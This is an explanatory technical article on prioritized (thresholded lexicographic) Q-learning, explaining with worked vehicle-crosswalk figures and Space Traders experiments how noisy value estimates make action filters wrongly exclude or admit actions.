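# Noisy value estimates and unstable action filtering in prioritized Q-learning

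## How prioritized Q-learning passes actions from one objective to the next

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm that Christopher Watkins developed in the 1980s, the agent estimates how much future reward each available action will bring and prefers the action with the highest estimate. Prioritized Q-learning extends this to tasks with several objectives in a fixed order of importance. The agent keeps a separate estimate for each objective, discards the actions that do poorly on the most important one, and compares only the remaining actions on the next. Most papers call this thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, after the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters agree.

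The usual alternative to ranking objectives is to weight them and add them up into one reward. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, accept this where all the objectives have a monetary value, but point out that designers often face quantities with no common unit, such as money, time and carbon emissions. Unlike a strict ranking, a weighted sum also lets a gain on one objective make up for a loss on a more important one, which a designer may want to forbid. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis on agents that follow social and legal norms, observes that if rewards have no upper limit, a large enough reward can outweigh any fixed penalty for breaking a rule.

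### Q-learning with one reward and with several

A vehicle approaching a crosswalk might rank safety above travel time. Its state s describes its speed and position and the pedestrians nearby. It has four actions: accelerate, keep speed, slow down and brake. Each action a brings a reward r and a new state s′. The simulated car in *Navigation In Urban Environments Amongst Pedestrians Using Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deshpande, Vaufreydaz and Spalanzani, 2021) has nearly the same four actions and ranks avoiding pedestrians above driving at the desired speed.

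Start with safety alone. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected total future reward if the vehicle takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. The vehicle does not know this number. It holds a Q-estimate, either as an entry in a table or as the output of a neural network, and corrects it after every step:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

The maximum runs over all actions a′ in the new state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The expression in square brackets is the learning target.

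Suppose the safety reward is 1 for getting through the crossing without a collision and 0 otherwise, with γ = 1. The Q-value is then the probability of getting through safely. If the current estimate is 0.90, the best estimate in the next state is 0.98 and α is 0.1, the new estimate is 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.908. No reward has arrived yet, so the whole correction comes from another estimate. This is called bootstrapping. It lets the agent learn before the journey ends, but it also carries errors in the next state's estimates back into this one.

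With two objectives, the reward is a vector (r₁, r₂), where r₁ is the safety reward and r₂ is minus the step's duration in seconds, so higher is better for both. The vehicle keeps separate Q-estimates for the two objectives, with Q₁ for safety, which has higher priority, and Q₂ for travel time. The rest of this section uses the invented figures below, which cover the same crosswalk in two conditions. For simplicity, the travel times are the same in both.

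| Action | Q₁, dry road | Q₁, icy road | Q₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 0.80 | 0.20 | −20 |
| Keep speed | 0.91 | 0.35 | −22 |
| Slow down | 0.96 | 0.48 | −25 |
| Brake | 0.98 | 0.50 | −30 |

### Three rules for filtering actions

Let A₀(s) be the set of all actions in state s. For each objective i, in order of priority, let Aᵢ(s) be the set of actions in Aᵢ₋₁(s) that pass objective i. Each of these sets is called an admissible set. With two objectives, the vehicle computes A₁ from the safety estimates and then takes the action in A₁ with the best travel time. Designers normally leave the last objective without a filter because no other objective comes after it. The published algorithms differ mainly in how they decide whether an action passes an objective.

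The oldest rule is the absolute threshold of Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998), in *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*. Their example was Leibniz's ass, a hungry animal halfway between two plates of food, which risks losing one plate to thieves whenever it goes to eat from the other. The ass needs a critical amount of food to survive, and anything beyond that amount earns no credit. Among the policies that keep it alive, the best is the one that loses the fewest plates. To express this, Gábor and colleagues cut the first value off at the critical level. Writing C for the threshold, the rule is:

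Aᵢ(s) = the actions a in Aᵢ₋₁(s) for which min(Cᵢ, Qᵢ(s, a)) is largest

With C₁ = 0.95, the clipped safety values on the dry road are 0.80, 0.91, 0.95 and 0.95. Slowing down and braking tie for the maximum, so A₁ contains those two actions. The vehicle slows down because that action's value for the next objective is −25, which is higher than braking's −30.

A tolerance band, or slack, measures each action against the best one available and not against a fixed number:

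Aᵢ(s) = the actions a in Aᵢ₋₁(s) with Qᵢ(s, a) ≥ max Qᵢ(s, a′) − τᵢ

Here the maximum is taken over Aᵢ₋₁(s), and τ is the width of the band. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Czarnecki, 2018) uses this form for a simulated car, partly because network estimates were found to be too inaccurate for a fixed threshold. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) also uses it. With τ₁ = 0.03, the cutoff on the dry road is 0.98 − 0.03 = 0.95, and the same two actions remain.

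The relative band replaces the fixed width with a fraction ρ of the best value:

Aᵢ(s) = the actions a in Aᵢ₋₁(s) with Qᵢ(s, a) ≥ ρᵢ · max Qᵢ(s, a′)

With ρ₁ = 0.97 the cutoff is 0.9506, and slowing down and braking again pass. Deshpande and colleagues published this rule in 2021. Tercan's 2022 master's thesis, *Solving MDPs with Thresholded Lexicographic Ordering Using Reinforcement Learning*, compares the three rules and lists this one as not yet proposed, so it seems to have gone largely unnoticed.

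These settings agree on the dry road only because of the numbers used above. On ice, the best safety value is 0.50. The tolerance band cuts off at 0.47 and keeps both braking and slowing down (0.48), so the vehicle slows down. The relative band cuts off at 0.485 and keeps only braking, because its margin shrinks with the best value. Every action falls well below the absolute threshold of 0.95. On an empty road, the absolute threshold is the loosest of the three. If the safety values there are 0.96, 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00, all four actions pass the threshold and the vehicle accelerates, while both bands cut off at 0.97 and exclude accelerating.

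Tercan and Prabhu illustrate thresholds and slacks with instructions for a trip. A threshold requires arriving within 30 minutes, while a slack allows taking up to 20 percent longer than the fastest possible trip. A threshold makes sense when the designer knows a level that is good enough and that the agent can reach. A slack doesn't require this knowledge, but it will admit an action with a 48 percent chance of a safe crossing if the best alternative has a 50 percent chance.

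The relative band also fails when the values are negative. Suppose the designer gives −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, instead of 1 for a safe crossing. The task is unchanged, but every safety value drops by exactly 1, so the dry-road column becomes −0.20, −0.09, −0.04 and −0.02. The tolerance band still admits slowing down and braking. The relative band's threshold is now 0.97 × −0.02 = −0.0194, which is higher than the best action's value, so no action passes. The rule of Deshpande and colleagues includes a clause that always admits the best action, so the set is never empty, but with negative values and a fraction below one, it contains only the best action. This matters in practice because safety rewards are often penalties; their vehicle loses 4 points for a collision. Alcaraz suggests a percentage margin that avoids this problem by using a share of the distance between the best and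 worst values, which stays the same when every value shifts by a constant.

### When the filter leaves only one action

On the icy road, every action's safety Q-value lies below the absolute threshold C, so min(C, Q) equals Q and clipping changes nothing. The rule then keeps only the action with the highest safety value, here braking, and travel time has no influence. Alcaraz writes this as an explicit step that selects the best action when none reaches the threshold. The rule therefore ignores differences in safety between actions that reach the threshold, but when none do, even the smallest difference decides which action it keeps.

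A tolerance of τ = 0 applies the same strict maximum in every state, so an action survives only if its value exactly equals the best. No two safety values in the table are equal, so the vehicle would brake on the dry road as well as on ice, losing five seconds to gain 0.02 in safety. Tercan concludes more generally that exact ties between policies are unlikely because values are real numbers, so a ranking without thresholds will mostly give the same result as optimizing the first objective alone.

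Exact ties occur when the first objective is a count. Alcaraz gives the example of an autonomous taxi that must pick up a customer, where the first value is minus the expected number of rule violations. Driving at 30 or 50 kilometres per hour breaks no rule, so both score 0. Driving at 70 breaks the speed limit and stopping on the road breaks a parking rule, so both score −1. The strict filter keeps the two legal speeds, and the second objective selects 50. Zero tolerance does what the designer wants here, provided the estimates are exact. Alcaraz also offers a version with a tolerance margin, for designers who find the strict rule too rigid about norms. He adds that when two values such as 0.999 and 0.998 have not finished converging, the strict rule would wrongly discard a nearly equivalent action, and the margin makes this less likely.

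Skalse and colleagues describe the 1998 algorithm as their own method with zero tolerance (τ = 0), whereas most other papers present it as the origin of thresholds. Both descriptions are right, because the 1998 algorithm first clips the values, which creates ties, and then keeps only the actions whose clipped value is exactly the maximum. Using an absolute threshold is thus the same as applying zero tolerance to clipped values.

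### The filter in the learning targets

So far the filter has served to choose an action. It also enters the learning rule. For objective i the update becomes:

Qᵢ(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Qᵢ(s, a) + α · [ rᵢ + γ · max Qᵢ(s′, a′) ], with a′ restricted to Aᵢ₋₁(s′)

Safety is the first objective, so A₀ contains every action and the update rule is ordinary Q-learning. The update for travel time takes the maximum only over actions that passed the safety filter in the next state.

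The table shows why. Suppose the vehicle is one second away from the dry crosswalk, so that r₂ = −1, and again γ = 1. A maximum over all four actions assumes that the vehicle will accelerate through the crossing, which gives a travel-time target of −1 − 20 = −21. But the safety filter forbids accelerating, and the best permitted action is slowing down, so the correct target is −1 − 25 = −26. In 1998, Gábor and colleagues warned that applying Q-learning to each component separately would make this error, because it would use the full set of actions instead of the restricted set. They did not test the corrected rule. Their experiments, on tic-tac-toe with winning or drawing ranked above finishing quickly, used a different algorithm that also learns a model of the game.

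Not all later work has followed the correction. *gTLO* (2022), which presents a neural-network method of this family, distinguishes three designs. The first learns the clipped values, as in 1998. The second learns ordinary Q-values for each objective independently and applies the threshold only when the agent acts, which brings back the −21 of the example. The third, which *gTLO* favours, learns unclipped values but accounts for the filter in the update. Li and Czarnecki do the same with their tolerance band.

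Learning clipped values can push acceptable actions below the threshold even when every estimate is exact. Suppose the threshold C₁ is 0.95 and the discount factor is 0.99. On the last step before a safe arrival, the clipped value is min(0.95, 1) = 0.95. One step earlier, the target is 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405, which is below the threshold even though the true discounted value, 0.99, is above it. The target falls further at each earlier step. Tercan and Prabhu show the effect in a small maze where the first objective is to reach a goal and the second is to avoid bad tiles. Only moves that lead directly into the goal can reach the threshold, so everywhere else the rule simply maximizes the first objective and the agent ignores the bad tiles. Gábor and colleagues had warned that their clipped equation was an approximation and could lose the optimal solution.

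Exploration, in which the agent occasionally takes a random action to gather new experience, may also depend on the filter. The basic algorithm of Skalse and colleagues draws random actions from the full set A₀. Li and Czarnecki instead let the program select one objective to explore for at each step and draw the random action from the set left by the objectives above it. When the vehicle explores for travel time, it tries only actions that pass the safety filter. It therefore gathers new data on actions outside A₁ only when it explores for safety.

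Because the same set of admissible actions determines both the action and the targets, a change in the safety estimates at one state can change the travel-time estimates at other states. If the safety estimate for slowing down on the dry road falls from 0.96 to 0.94, braking becomes the only admissible action under all three rules with the settings above. The vehicle then brakes at the crosswalk, and the travel-time target one second before the crosswalk drops from −26 to −31, although nothing about the journey has changed.

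## How errors in value estimates change the set of allowed actions

When the safety estimate for slowing down fell from 0.96 to 0.94, below the threshold of 0.95, the vehicle at the dry crosswalk began to brake. If the true value is still 0.96, this is a wrongful exclusion, because the filter has removed an action that the true values would allow. The reverse error, a wrongful admission, happens if the estimate for keeping speed rises from its true value of 0.91 to 0.96. Keeping speed then passes the threshold, and the vehicle does it because it is the fastest of the three admitted actions. Chatter happens when estimates drift back and forth across the threshold, so the admissible set keeps switching although the task stays the same.

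The arithmetic with these figures illustrates how the failures arise and does not measure any real system.

### Why small errors can be expensive

An agent with a single objective loses little from small errors in its value estimates. If every estimate is within ε of the true value, the agent can choose a worse action only when that action's estimate is at least as high as the best action's. The chosen action's true value is therefore at most 2ε lower than the best action's. With errors of up to 0.02, a vehicle that ranked actions by safety alone would lose at most 0.04 in safety value.

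Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, point out that this protection is lost with several objectives, especially when actions are filtered by a threshold. Two actions can have nearly the same value for the filtered objective and very different values for the others. The value of slowing down is only 0.01 above the threshold, so an error slightly larger than that excludes it and delays the vehicle by five seconds. If braking took five minutes instead of 30 seconds, the same error would delay the vehicle by more than four minutes. The delay depends on the travel times, not on the size of the error.

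Small errors matter less when they wrongly admit an action. If no error exceeds ε, an action that passes an absolute threshold C has a true value of at least C − ε, and one that passes a tolerance band of width τ is at most τ + 2ε worse than the best action. A single wrong admission therefore reduces safety only slightly unless some error is large. Large errors can come from a run of lucky outcomes or from a bias that builds up over many steps.

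### Random outcomes under a constant learning rate

Suppose the vehicle learns the value of slowing down directly from outcomes, with 1 for a safe crossing and 0 for a collision. Each update keeps a share 1 − α of the old estimate and adds a share α of the new outcome. Let v be the variance of the outcomes and V the long-run variance of the estimate. If the outcomes are independent, V must satisfy

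V = (1 − α)² · V + α² · v, and therefore V = α / (2 − α) · v

The variance of the estimate does not go to zero, however long the vehicle trains. For an action that succeeds 96 percent of the time, v is 0.96 × 0.04 = 0.0384, so the estimate's standard deviation is 0.045 at α = 0.1, 0.014 at α = 0.01 and 0.004 at α = 0.001.

At α = 0.1, one collision lowers the estimate from 0.96 to 0.864, and the vehicle needs ten safe crossings to raise it above 0.95 again. At α = 0.01, one collision leaves the estimate just above the threshold, but a second soon afterwards pushes it below. If the errors are roughly normal, the estimate for slowing down is below 0.95 after about 24 percent of updates at this rate, and the estimate for keeping speed is above it after about 2 percent. At α = 0.001, the estimate for slowing down is below 0.95 after about 1 percent of updates. *Addressing the issue of stochastic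 environments and local decision-making* (Ding, 2022) attributes an agent's unstable choices in the test problem Space Traders, with a constant learning rate of 0.01, to this kind of movement in the estimates.

These percentages are shares of updates, not of time. Once the vehicle excludes slowing down, the estimate for that action can recover only through exploration, so an unlucky streak can keep a good action out for much longer than the formula suggests. If the vehicle wrongly admits a fast action, it takes that action often, and new outcomes pull the estimate back down, though some of those outcomes are collisions.

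The formula covers one estimate with independent outcomes. For Q-learning as a whole, *Constant Stepsize Q-learning* (Zhang and Xie, 2024) proves that the estimates converge to a stationary distribution rather than a single point when the learning rate α is constant. The paper's bound on the variance of that distribution is proportional to α, up to a logarithmic factor. *Prelimit Coupling and Steady-State Convergence of Constant-stepsize Nonsmooth Contractive SA* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2024) also obtains a long-run squared error of order α when the samples are independent. The typical error therefore shrinks with the square root of the learning rate, so reducing it tenfold requires a rate a hundred times smaller.

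A learning rate that falls to zero can remove this noise, but it may take a very long time. The standard conditions for convergence require the rates to have an infinite sum and their squares to have a finite sum. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) compared several schedules on a two-state machine-replacement problem with true values of 5.34 and 4.31. After 20,000 steps, a constant rate of 0.05 had settled at an error of 0.17. A rate of 1/n, where n counts the visits to a state, meets both conditions but still left an error of 1.71. The experiment evaluated a fixed policy and had no filter, but it helps to explain why designers keep using constant rates.

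### Overestimation from taking the maximum

Random outcomes make estimates too high about as often as too low, but the maximum in the Q-learning target adds an upward bias. Suppose n actions have the same true value and their estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ. Each estimate is correct on average, but the largest one is too high by an expected 0.56σ for two actions, 1.03σ for four and 1.54σ for ten. Rawat simulated larger sets and found about 2.07σ for 32 actions. The expected excess is at most σ√(2 ln n). *QSIM* (2026) derives this bound for teams of agents, where the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the size of the team. The bias rises slowly with the number of actions but in direct proportion to the noise.

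Overestimation also depends on the action gap. When Rawat put the best of eight actions one unit ahead of the rest, the bias at σ = 0.25 fell from 0.36 to less than 0.002, because the best action almost always had the highest estimate. At σ = 1, the same gap only reduced the bias from 1.42 to 0.67. Overestimation is therefore worst in states where several actions are nearly equal, which are also the states where a filter ought to keep several actions available for the next objective.

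The proofs for a constant learning rate α show a similar dependence on ties. Zhang and colleagues found a long-run bias proportional to √α when some reachable state has more than one optimal action. Zhang and Xie found a bias proportional to α when the optimal policy is unique. Cutting α to a quarter therefore halves the bias when there are ties and quarters it when the policy is unique. Zhang and Xie also show that averaging the estimates over time removes the random fluctuation but not the bias.

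Estimation errors can make the worse of two moves look better, as in a textbook problem that *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) uses. One move ends the task with a reward of 0. The other leads to a state with eight actions, each with an average reward of −0.1 and a variance of 1, so the agent should end the task. With a constant learning rate of α = 0.1, the variance formula gives each of the eight estimates a standard deviation of 0.23. If their errors are independent and normal, the largest estimate averages −0.1 + 1.42 × 0.23, or about +0.23, which is higher than the reward of 0 for ending the task.

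Bootstrapping then carries the inflated maximum back to the previous state, where the agent takes another maximum. *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning* (2021) shows that if the initial errors average zero, the average error never becomes negative, and that each further maximum can increase it. Suppose the vehicle must pass through five more states, each with four equally safe actions and σ = 0.01. With a discount factor of 1, each state adds about 0.01, so the current estimate is about 0.05 too high. That would lift an action with a true value of 0.91 above the threshold of 0.95. In a very long task with a discount factor of 0.99, the total error approaches 100 times the error from a single state.

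The same paper notes that the bias can differ across actions. An action that leads to states with many options collects more bias than one that leads to states with few, so the agent tends to prefer it. Neural networks also add approximation error, so Ding and colleagues expect worse problems with them than with the tables they studied.

### What the direction of the error does to each filter

An error shared by every action affects the two main filters in nearly the opposite way to an error in one action. The table shows the effects of several errors in the dry crosswalk case, with a threshold of 0.95 and a tolerance band of 0.03. The travel times are exact, so the vehicle takes the fastest action that each filter allows.

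| Error in the safety estimates | Absolute threshold admits | Vehicle's action | Tolerance band admits | Vehicle's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Slow down, brake | Slows down | Slow down, brake | Slows down |
| All four 0.05 too high | Keep speed, slow down, brake | Keeps speed | Slow down, brake | Slows down |
| All four 0.05 too low | Brake | Brakes | Slow down, brake | Slows down |
| Brake 0.02 too high | Slow down, brake | Slows down | Brake | Brakes |
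| Keep speed 0.09 too high | Keep speed, slow down, brake | Keeps speed | Keep speed, brake | Keeps speed |
| Slow down and brake 0.05 too low | Brake | Brakes | Keep speed, slow down, brake | Keeps speed |

A shared bias moves all the estimates by the same amount, so the tolerance band still allows the same actions. With an absolute threshold, a shared upward bias pushes bad actions above the threshold. A shared downward bias can leave no action above it, in which case the rule falls back to the strict maximum and the vehicle brakes. The relative band, which keeps actions valued at least ρ times the best value, is almost as robust to shared bias as the tolerance band, because a bias of b loosens it by (1 − ρ) · b, or 0.0015 for ρ = 0.97 and b = 0.05.

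The tolerance band is more sensitive than an absolute threshold to an error in one action's estimate. Overestimating braking by 0.02 raises the cutoff from 0.95 to 0.97, which excludes slowing down even though its own estimate is correct. An absolute threshold tests each action separately, so the same error would not affect slowing down. When the overestimated action is itself unsafe, the band can both admit that action and exclude a safe one. If the estimate for accelerating rose to 1.02, as a neural network's output could, the cutoff would be 0.99 and accelerating would be the only action allowed.

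Underestimating the safest actions lowers the tolerance band's cutoff. In the last row of the table, this error makes the absolute threshold too strict but the tolerance band too permissive. Deliberately lowering the safety estimates can therefore make a tolerance band more permissive, depending on which actions' estimates fall the most.

Research on safe reinforcement learning usually tracks a cost that should stay low rather than a safety value that should stay high. Taking the minimum of noisy cost estimates makes the cost look too low, which is equivalent to overestimating safety. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that a common method severely underestimates cost and complies poorly with the constraint, and argues that bootstrapping can turn small errors into large ones. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe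 Exploration* (2026) identifies underestimated cost as a key factor in constraint violations during training. Li and Kooij (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, attribute violations to biased cost estimates combined with exploration that ignores cost. All three papers study agents that maximize a reward subject to a limit on total cost. They are good evidence that agents underestimate cost in practice, but they don't measure how often a ranked filter admits the wrong action.

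*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) explains that errors in the reward estimates do no harm as long as they leave the order of the actions intact, whereas a cost estimate that is too low may produce an unsafe policy. A tolerance band falls between these cases because it requires the differences between the actions' values to be correct, but not the values themselves. If the network doubled every safety value, the order would stay the same, but the gap between slowing down and braking would grow from 0.02 to 0.04, and slowing down would no longer fit within the band.

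### How often noise separates two equal actions

Suppose two actions have the same true safety value and their estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ. The difference between the estimates has a standard deviation of √2 · σ, or about 1.41σ. The filter drops one of the actions whenever this difference exceeds the width of the tolerance band. This always happens with zero tolerance, about 48 percent of the time with a band of 1σ, 16 percent with 2σ, and 3 percent with 3σ.

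Since the two actions have equal value, either is equally likely to be the one dropped, and the set keeps changing as the estimates fluctuate. The problem worsens with more actions, and with four tied actions, even a 3σ band excludes at least one about 15 percent of the time.

Braking is truly 0.02 safer than slowing down, so a band of 0.03 leaves slowing down a margin of 0.01, the same as its margin above the absolute threshold. At α = 0.01, however, the band would exclude slowing down about 28 percent of the time and the threshold about 24 percent, because the band depends on two noisy estimates and the threshold on only one. A wider band would exclude slowing down less often but would also admit worse actions.

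### The next objective picks among the mistakes

A wrongly admitted action changes what the vehicle does only if it beats the other allowed actions on the next objective, which here is travel time. When slowing down is the right choice, the vehicle won't take a wrongly admitted action that is even slower, but it will keep its speed if the filter wrongly admits keeping speed. Designers rank objectives because they expect them to conflict, so the actions that do badly on safety will often be the ones that do best on travel time.

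Even if the filter rarely admits any given unsafe action, the vehicle can still take unsafe actions often, because it picks the fastest action admitted. Suppose a state has ten safe actions and ten unsafe ones, and every unsafe action is faster than every safe one. The filter always admits the safe actions and wrongly admits each unsafe one with a probability of 2 percent, independently of the others. The probability that it admits at least one unsafe action is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent, and whenever it does, the vehicle takes an unsafe action. If the vehicle instead picked at random from the admitted actions, it would take an unsafe one only about 2 percent of the time.

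### Errors that reach other objectives and other states

The travel-time target one second before the dry crosswalk is −26 when slowing down is admissible and −31 when it is not. If the safety filter excludes slowing down in 24 percent of updates, the target averages 0.76 × (−26) + 0.24 × (−31) = −27.2, although the vehicle always takes either 26 or 31 seconds. An exclusion usually lasts for many updates, so the estimate drifts towards −31 during the exclusion and back towards −26 afterwards instead of staying at −27.2.

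Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2024), in *Value Function Interference and Greedy Action Selection in Value-Based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe a closely related problem, which they call value function interference. Their example has three objectives, and an outcome's utility is twice the first value minus the product of the other two. One action leads to a state with two equally good continuations, (7, −1, −5) and (7, −5, −1), each with a utility of 9. The other action leads to (8, −3, −3), with a utility of 7. If the agent switches between the two continuations, its estimate for the first action moves towards their average, (7, −3, −3), which has a utility of 5. The agent then prefers the second action, which gives 2 units less utility than either continuation.

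In trials by Vamplew and colleagues, intermediate learning rates led to the wrong policy most often. The first action keeps its lead only while its estimate is close to one of the two real outcomes, within about 15 percent of the distance between them. A low learning rate leaves the estimate near the outcome where it started, and a high one moves it close to the other, so intermediate rates are the most likely to leave it in between. The example has an exact tie and uses a utility function instead of a filter, but Vamplew and colleagues expect noisy estimates to cause the same problem without a tie, particularly with thresholds.

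With a third objective, the disturbance can also change which actions pass a second filter. Suppose the vehicle can reach its destination in 26 seconds through the crosswalk or in 27 by another road, and it keeps only routes within 3 seconds of the best travel-time estimate before it compares fuel use. Both routes normally pass. If chatter at the crosswalk lowers the value estimate for that route from −26 to −31, the other road becomes the best at −27, the cutoff becomes −30, and the crosswalk route is excluded. An error in a safety estimate at one state has then removed an option from the fuel comparison at another.

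Tercan and Prabhu describe this dependence as circular, since the values determine which actions are acceptable and the acceptable actions determine the values. Errors in the travel-time estimates cannot enter the safety targets, because no filter restricts those targets, but they do influence which actions the vehicle takes and therefore where it gathers data. One design compared in *gTLO* updates every objective independently, which also prevents the filter from affecting the lower-priority targets. Its travel-time target before the crosswalk is wrong and stays at −21 regardless of which actions the filter allows.

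Errors also add up over an episode, one complete run of the task. If each step has a probability p of a wrongful admission and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one in N steps is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For N = 100, this is about 63 percent with p = 1 percent and about 10 percent with p = 0.1 percent. Independence is a strong assumption, because an estimate changes little within one episode and a neural network tends to make similar errors in similar states. The errors will probably cluster, so fewer episodes will contain a wrongful admission, but the affected episodes will contain several. The expected number per episode is p · N whether or not the errors cluster.

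## Tabular experiments that isolate noisy estimates

The most direct evidence that noise disrupts a prioritized filter comes from Space Traders, a very small test problem. The agents store their Q-estimates in tables, so no neural network adds errors. Ding and colleagues trained agents with a constant learning rate and again with a rate that fell to zero, which reduces the noise without changing the rest of the experiment. The counts in their 2025 journal article match those in the 2024 preprint wherever both report the same experiment.

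### The Space Traders task

*The impact of environmental stochasticity on value-based multiobjective reinforcement learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2021) used Space Traders to study tasks with random outcomes. A ship delivers cargo from planet A to planet B and returns with the payment. The task has two states, one for each planet, and three actions in each. The Indirect route always succeeds but is slow. The Direct route is faster, but pirates stop the ship 10 percent of the time. Teleporting takes no time but fails 15 percent of the time. A failure on either leg ends the episode.

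Success is the higher-priority objective. The agent receives 1 for getting home and 0 otherwise, so the Q-value for success is a probability. The filter applies an absolute threshold of 0.88 to this value. The other objective is the negative of the time taken. With three actions in each of two states, there are nine possible policies, each named by the initials of its two actions. Under DI, for example, the agent takes the Direct route out and the Indirect route back.

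| Policy | Probability of success | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| TT | 0.7225 | 0 |
| DT | 0.765 | 5.5 |
| TD | 0.765 | 6.7 |
| TI | 0.85 | 8.5 |
| IT | 0.85 | 12.0 |
| DD | 0.81 | 12.6 |
| DI | 0.90 | 14.5 |
| ID | 0.90 | 19.9 |
| II | 1.00 | 22.0 |

Only DI, ID and II reach the threshold, and DI is the fastest of them, so it is the best policy. The threshold applies to the average over many trips, because each trip either succeeds or fails.

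For each condition, Ding and colleagues trained 20 independent agents for 20,000 episodes each. The learning rate either stayed at 0.01 or fell linearly from there to zero over training. The agents explored by choosing actions at random, favoring those they rated higher, and this randomness decreased during training but didn't disappear. At the end of each run, the researchers recorded the policy the agent would follow without exploring.

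### Accurate estimates lead the standard algorithm to the wrong policy

With a constant learning rate, the standard algorithm ended on DI in only 1 of 20 runs, on ID in 13, on II in 4 and on IT in 2. When the learning rate decayed, which reduces noise, all 20 runs ended on ID, so noise does not seem to explain why the algorithm rarely ended on DI.

This happens because the agent chooses each action from local information. Suppose every estimate is exact. At planet B, the success values are 1.0 for Indirect, 0.9 for Direct and 0.85 for Teleport. The threshold excludes Teleport, and Direct is faster than Indirect, so the agent takes Direct home however it reached B. At planet A, the probability of completing the whole trip is then 0.9 for Indirect, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for Direct and 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765 for Teleport. Only Indirect meets the threshold, so the agent follows ID, which is as safe as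 DI but takes 5.4 units longer.

An agent that has flown out by the Direct route needs a safe route home, because one trip in ten has already failed. But the failed trips never reach B, so the values at B do not reflect them. Keeping a running total of the rewards the agent expects to have collected so far in the episode, as the standard algorithm does, doesn't help, because the success reward is zero until the ship gets home. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) first reported this fault and warned that an agent may settle on a dominated policy, one that another policy beats on some objective and at least equals on the rest.

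Noise explains the runs that ended elsewhere. If an agent ends on IT, its estimate for teleporting home has risen from 0.85 to above 0.88, which is a wrongful admission. If it takes Indirect home, its estimate for Direct has fallen from 0.90 to below 0.88, which is a wrongful exclusion. The single run that found the best policy therefore succeeded because of an error, since accurate estimates at B always favour Direct.

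### What Vamplew and colleagues had already seen

Vamplew and colleagues had obtained nearly the same mixture with the same constant rate. They report 12 runs ending on ID, 4 on II, 2 on IT and 1 on DI, which accounts for 19 of their 20 runs. They attribute the DI result to chance.

They also traced the choices at planet B through one run in which exploration fell almost to zero. Around episodes 8,500 and 9,500, the estimate for Teleport rose above the threshold. The agent began teleporting, the ship failed more often than estimated, and the estimate fell back. Around episode 13,500, the estimate for Direct fell below the threshold. The agent stopped taking that route and explored too little to correct the estimate, so Direct stayed excluded until training ended. Because the agent now chose Indirect at B, it should have switched to DI, but it had also stopped trying Direct at A, and it finished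 on II. As expected, the wrongful exclusion lasted much longer than the two wrongful admissions.

In another task, the same researchers found noisy estimates even without random transitions. The first step gives 1 or 3 points on the first objective with equal probability, and the second step offers five actions. The average total must reach 4.4. The best action adds 2.5 points to the expected 2, so its total of 4.5 passes by 0.1. In one of 20 runs, the random reward averaged 1.891 during training. The agent estimated a total of 4.391, so it rejected the best action and chose one that scores 5 instead of 6 on the other objective. It had estimated the random reward with a plain average of the rewards it received, so the error came from an unlucky sample, not from a constant learning rate.

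Vamplew and colleagues connect this run to an earlier study of theirs, also from 2021, on agents designed to avoid side effects. In that study too, thresholds turned small errors in the estimates into large differences between final policies. They suggest testing whether smoother ways of combining objectives are less sensitive to noise.

### Two attempts to correct the local choice

Decay cannot correct the standard algorithm's choice at B, so Ding and colleagues looked for changes that would let the agent find DI, starting with the rewards. They gave failure a reward of −1 on the success objective, so a trip scores between −1 and 1 and the equivalent threshold is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76.

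An agent that flies out by the Direct route now arrives at B with an expected running total of −0.1. Taking Direct home adds 0.8, for a total of 0.7, which fails, while Indirect adds 1, for a total of 0.9, which passes. Accurate estimates therefore lead to DI. With a constant learning rate, 10 of 20 runs ended with DI, and with a decaying one, all 20 did.

This correction depends on when the penalty arrives. When the researchers added a third state to the Direct route out, which delayed the failure by a step, the running total at B went back to zero. With decay, all 20 runs ended on ID. With a constant rate, 14 ended on ID and none on DI.

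The other attempt was an algorithm called MOSS, short for multi-objective stochastic state Q-learning, which keeps statistics across episodes. For each state s, it estimates the share p of episodes that reach s, the average reward P collected on the way there, and the average return E of episodes that never reach s. It then rates each action a by its effect on the average over all episodes:

U(a) = p · [P + Q(s, a)] + (1 − p) · E

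If the ship flies out by the Direct route, it reaches B in 90 percent of episodes and fails in the rest. Taking Direct home therefore gives a success score of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and taking Indirect home gives 0.9 × 1 = 0.90. Only Indirect passes, as it should. MOSS ended on DI in 15 of 20 runs with a constant rate and in all 20 with decay.

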